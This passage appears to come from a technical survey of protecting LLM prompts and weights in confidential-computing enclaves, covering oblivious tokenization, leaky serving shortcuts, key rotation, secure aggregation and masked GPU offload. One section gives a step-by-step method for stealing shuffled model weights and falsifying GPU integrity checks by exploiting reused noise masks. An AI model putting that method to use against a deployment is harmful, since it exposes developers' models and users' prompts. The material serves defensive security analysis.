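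The shuffling made a straightforward version of this tokenizer 114 times slower than an ordinary one. OTRO, a tokenizer that Lee and colleagues built for confidential guests, avoids most of this delay. Because a tokenizer never changes its tables, OTRO can keep many copies of them, each in its own secret order, and use one while it reshuffles others. For Llama 3.1 it keeps 29 copies, each usable for 16,000 lookups, or about 1,000 tokens, before it needs reshuffling. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the processor tokenizes the next.

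The team tested OTRO in a TDX guest with an H100. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, except where the table names one model:

| What the team measured | Compared with an ordinary tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 2,000-word prompt | 1.8 to 2.1 times as long |
| Wait for the first token, 100,000-word prompt | 2.4% to 4.1% shorter |
| Requests per second at full load, Llama | 1% to 2% fewer |
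| Slowest 1% of first tokens at lower load, Llama | Up to 27.7% later |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2 to 2.4 GB |

The delay on short prompts is less serious than it sounds, because the first token still arrived after about 260 milliseconds. The small gain on long prompts comes from the chunking, which an ordinary tokenizer could also use. OTRO worked less well with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that the GPU processes too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up. Even for long prompts, the wait stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as long.

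OTRO also protects the step that turns the model's tokens back into text. This has almost no effect on speed because the model produces only one token every few tens of milliseconds.

#### What OTRO still reveals

The host can still see how long a prompt is. Lee and colleagues used 20,000 real chat prompts to measure how much this reveals. An attacker who had the full list and knew a prompt's length could narrow it down to about 46 candidates on average. An attacker who also counted the tokenizer's lookups could narrow it down to about three. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups to round the count up, which brings the number of candidates back to about 46. Real attackers rarely have a list of every possible prompt, and a service can reduce the leak further by padding prompts to a few standard lengths.

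OTRO's working memory can also reveal the length of each word and the number of tokens in it. A list of word lengths gives an attacker more information than the prompt's total length, so Lee and colleagues seem too quick to dismiss this leak on the grounds that the total is visible anyway. OTRO also doesn't hide differences in instruction timing, which a host that single-steps the guest might exploit. It is still a large improvement over a tokenizer that exposes the words themselves.

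#### Shortcuts to switch off

A protected tokenizer is of little use if the host can recover the prompt from the model's behaviour. Jo and colleagues recommend switching off neuron skipping, the shortcut that their SparSEEty attack exploited, and warn about several others. The settings below would suit sensitive prompts:

| Shortcut | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping inactive neurons | Off | Gives up a speedup of as much as 2 times |
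| Reusing results for prompts that begin alike | Only within one user's conversations | The GPU repeats work for each user |
| Speculative decoding | Off | Slower answers, especially for predictable text |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Part of the model, so keep different users' requests in separate batches | The GPU handles fewer requests at once |
| The tokenizer's cache of recent merges | Off | Slower tokenization of repeated words |

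Only the first drawback comes with a measurement. Lee and colleagues switched off the merge cache in the ordinary tokenizer too, so their comparison leaves out the slowdown from losing it. They also switched off an option, on by default for Llama 3.1, that looks up whole words directly, because it reveals which words are single tokens. The tokenizer's output did not change.

A service that needs neuron skipping could store the weights in a random order on an encrypted disk, so that the host doesn't know which neuron is where. But the order stays the same between requests, and Jo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can send prompts could work out the order.

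### Leaving less to steal

Some attacks will succeed anyway, and the design of the service determines how much the attacker gets. Suppose a guest handles 24,000 prompts a day and the host records all its encrypted traffic. An attacker who extracts a connection key that lasts all day can decrypt all of them. If the guest changes its key every hour and erases the old one, the attacker can decrypt only about 1,000.

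Short-lived keys don't help while an intruder is inside the guest, because the intruder can read each new key. Restarting guests regularly from a clean image removes the intruder, who then has to repeat the attack. A service can restart a few guests at a time so that users don't notice the model reloading. It should also erase prompts as soon as it has answered them, and keep them out of crash reports.

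Some services have to keep data, for example to train a model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google handles this. Phones encrypt their data with keys that a service inside an enclave manages, and each upload carries a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it, so an administrator can't later run a different program on the data. The key service is then the most valuable target, so it needs the strictest acceptance policy.

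#### Splitting the weights

A developer can divide a model's layers among several machines and give each machine a key to only its own part. This protects the weights better against a single stolen key than against a flaw that all the machines share. If an attacker had a 10% chance of breaking into each of five machines, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five parts would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. In practice the chances are not independent, because an attacker with a method like StackWarp can use it on every machine of the same type.

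It also makes prompts less safe. Every prompt passes through all five machines as intermediate results, and an attacker may need to read only one machine's share. If each machine has the same 10% chance of being compromised, the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Much of a prompt's meaning can be recovered from a model's intermediate results. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn these results back into text. Prompts recovered from the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B scored 80% for similarity in meaning to the originals, and those recovered from the model's final step scored 77%. Splitting therefore suits developers who mainly want to protect the weights, but a service whose priority is protecting prompts should use as few machines as possible.

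#### Keeping the operator from choosing the server

An operator who has compromised one server in a thousand would want to route a particular person's prompts to it. An outside relay makes this difficult only if nothing else in the request identifies the user. InfoQ (2025) reports that NCC Group examined such a relay in its audit of Google's Private AI Compute. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the auditors concluded that users are well protected from malicious insiders, but that outsiders could see their data if "Google, as a whole organization," decided to allow it.

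The user's device could go further by picking a server at random from a public list, so that the operator's load balancer can't choose it. This prevents targeting but spreads the risk across users. If each prompt goes to a random server, someone who sends 20 prompts a day has about a 45% chance that at least one reaches the compromised server within a month. The attacker gets scattered prompts from many people but no complete record of anyone.

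#### Publishing software versions

A public log prevents the operator from quietly giving one user a different program, because the user's device rejects any program that isn't in the log. The log works only if outsiders can find out what each entry does. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that analyses how people use AI features. It reports that all the parts that affect privacy are open source, that anyone can rebuild them and get identical files, and that the signatures of the analyses are public.

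A log is no defence against a host that interferes with a good program or copies its launch measurement.

### Relying less on the enclave

Several designs add a second protection so that an attacker who breaks the enclave still doesn't get everything. How much this helps depends on what the service has to compute.

#### Noise and secure aggregation

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's data went into it. A setting called ε controls the amount of noise. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1 and 2.7 if ε is 1.

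The system that Google Research describes runs a Gemma 3 model in an enclave to sort transcripts into topics, and publishes only noisy totals. Even if a developer writes a prompt that singles out one user, the totals won't reveal that user's answer. But the transcripts are readable inside the enclave, so the noise doesn't protect them from a host that breaks in.

Phones could instead add the noise before they send anything. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) notes that this makes the results less accurate. If 10,000 phones each add independent noise, the total has √10,000 = 100 times as much noise as it would if the server added the same amount once.

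Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from May 2026, describes a way to protect individual data without this loss by combining an enclave with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals a sum but not the numbers in it. In a simple version, three phones hold the values 4, 7 and 2 and add masks of 50, −20 and −30, which sum to zero. The server receives 54, −13 and −28. Each number alone reveals nothing useful, but together they add up to 13, the correct total.

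Google's version uses more advanced cryptography, and each phone has to send only one message. The individual values never appear in readable form, even inside the enclave, so an attacker would have to break both the enclave and the cryptography to see them. Of these designs, this one protects best against a hardware flaw, but it works only for totals, so it wouldn't work for a chatbot, which has to process one person's whole prompt.

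Homomorphic encryption would allow that without an enclave. In August 2026 Google presented HEIR, an open-source compiler that helps developers write programs that compute on encrypted data. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) gives spam and virus detection as examples of features that ordinary end-to-end encryption rules out. Because homomorphic encryption is so slow, small tasks like these are a more realistic use for it than chatbots.

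#### Enclaves from two makers

*TeeDAO* (2026) proposes combining enclaves from different makers, so that an attacker needs more than a flaw in one maker's processors. The idea suits a key server well. To protect the key 1011, for example, the developer picks a random number, 0110, and gives it to an Intel machine. The developer then flips the key's bits wherever the random number has a 1 and gives the result, 1101, to an AMD machine. An attacker who reads only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key, but combining the two restores it.

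Each machine separately checks the inference server's attestation report before it releases its half of the key. An attacker who breaks only the AMD machine, for instance with Fabricked, gets a half that is useless on its own. But the inference server has to reassemble the key to load the weights, so an attack on that server still works. Both machines may also accept the same forged report from it. Someone with physical access could attack both makers' machines, so the developer should keep the two machines in buildings run by different companies.

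#### An enclave and an untrusted GPU

Confidential GPUs are expensive, and older GPUs have no confidential mode, so researchers have looked for ways to let an enclave use an ordinary GPU without exposing the prompt to it. Most of a language model's work is multiplication by weights, and the enclave can disguise the numbers it sends. Suppose the input is 5 and the weight is 3. The enclave adds a random mask of 40 and sends 45. The GPU returns 3 × 45 = 135. The enclave subtracts 3 × 40 = 120 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5.

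The enclave needs the product of the mask and the weight. Computing it on the spot would take as long as the original multiplication, so practical schemes prepare masks in advance.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues built SpliTEE this way, with differential-privacy noise as the mask. They ran Llama 3.2 3B with a TDX guest and an ordinary GPU:

| Setup | Time compared with the GPU alone |
|---|---|
| Whole model in the TDX guest | 14 times |
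| SpliTEE | 8.4 times |

In their tests with noise at ε = 1, the text that their attack recovered scored only about 5% for similarity to the original prompts. The masks cause small rounding errors, but 84 of 100 answers were still identical to those of the unprotected model, and the rest meant nearly the same.

SpliTEE's formal guarantee covers sending one set of numbers to the GPU, but a real prompt requires sending a new set for many steps in every layer and for every token of the answer. Covering them all would take far too much noise, so the evidence for privacy is that the team's own attack failed. The design also assumes that the GPU's operator may try to read the data but will run the computation correctly. It doesn't check the GPU's results, so a malicious host could change the answers. The prompt is readable in the TDX guest, and the weights are readable on the GPU.

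The speed test also used masks made in advance, but a server that is busy all day would still have to spend time making them. A confidential H100 loses far less speed, so a service that can get one should use it. SpliTEE protects prompts from the GPU but not from a flaw in the processor.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with a GPU that might return false results during training. The enclave keeps the model and the source of random noise, and repeats a random selection of the GPU's calculations to check them. If it repeats 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching a GPU that falsifies 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that makes a single well-placed change.

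#### How reused noise exposed the weights

Saini, Jiang and Liu broke a group of schemes that split work in this way (*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, February 2026). These schemes protect a developer's model on a customer's computer. The developer shuffles the weights into a secret order, which makes them useless on their own, and an enclave stores that order. The enclave masks the numbers it sends to the GPU so that the customer can't work out the order from them.

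Fresh masks are slow to prepare. A shortcut is to store a small set of masks, often ten, together with their products, and mix them in new random proportions each time. For Llama 3 8B, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with the shortcut.

The mixtures look random but follow a pattern. Suppose the enclave sends three numbers at a time and has only one stored mask, (1, 2, 3), which it multiplies by a new random number each time and adds to the true numbers. If the true numbers are (4, 1, 6) and the random number is 10, the GPU receives (14, 21, 36). An attacker can double the first number and subtract the second, which gives 28 − 21 = 7. The true numbers also give 8 − 1 = 7. The mask cancels out whatever the random number is, because its second number is twice its first.

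With ten stored masks the calculation is longer, but the principle is the same:

1. The attacker feeds the enclave zeros a little more than ten times. The outputs are pure noise and reveal the pattern.
2. The attacker builds a filter that removes any noise with this pattern.
3. The attacker feeds in inputs with a single 1 in a different position each time. After filtering, each output shows where the enclave moved that position.

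Stealing one layer of Llama 3 8B took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B took about 101 minutes. The stolen 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the enclave.

A related attack defeated the checks that two systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect false results from the GPU. Their enclaves hide test inputs with known outputs among the real work, and create these tests by mixing inputs from a small stored set. An attacker can recognise the mixtures, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

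Storing more masks, or choosing a random subset each time, slowed the attacks, but they still succeeded every time. Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect enclave, so patching the processor wouldn't help either. They ran the attacks on simulations of the schemes, but the flaw is mathematical, so real products with the same shortcut should be just as vulnerable.

SpliTEE avoids the flaw by using each mask only once. Anyone considering a product of this kind should ask whether it ever reuses a mask or mixes masks from a stored set. If it does, they should assume that the customer can steal the model.

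### Which measure helps against which attack

| Measure | Host changes what the guest computes | Host watches memory accesses | Attacker has a stolen key or forged report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow stacks | Stops changed return addresses, not changed data | No help | No help | Not measured |
| Checking RSA signatures before release | Stops key theft through faulty signatures | No help | No help | About 3% more work per signature (estimate) |
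| No logins, sudo or outside code in the guest | Removes easy targets | No help | No help | Harder to investigate faults |
| OTRO | No help | Hides the words, but not the prompt's length | No help | First token up to 2.1 times as late for short prompts; 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory |
| No neuron skipping | No help | Stops SparSEEty | No help | Loses a speedup of up to 2 times |
| Short-lived keys and no stored prompts | Fewer prompts lost | No help | Fewer prompts lost | Not measured |
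| Weights split across machines | Part of the model lost per machine; prompts less safe | Prompts less safe | Part of the model lost per key | More traffic between machines |
| Random choice of server | Attacker can't pick a user | Attacker can't pick a user | Attacker can't pick a user | Not measured |
| Public software log | No help | No help | Exposes secret versions, but not copied measurements | Outsiders have to read it |
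| Secure aggregation in an enclave | Hides individual values; totals may be wrong | Hides individual values | Hides individual values | Works only for totals |
| Key split between two makers' enclaves | Protects the key server, not the inference server | Protects the key server, not the inference server | One stolen half is useless; a forged report may fool both | A second key server |
| Ordinary GPU with single-use masks | No help | No help | No help; protects prompts only from the GPU | 8.4 times the GPU's normal time |
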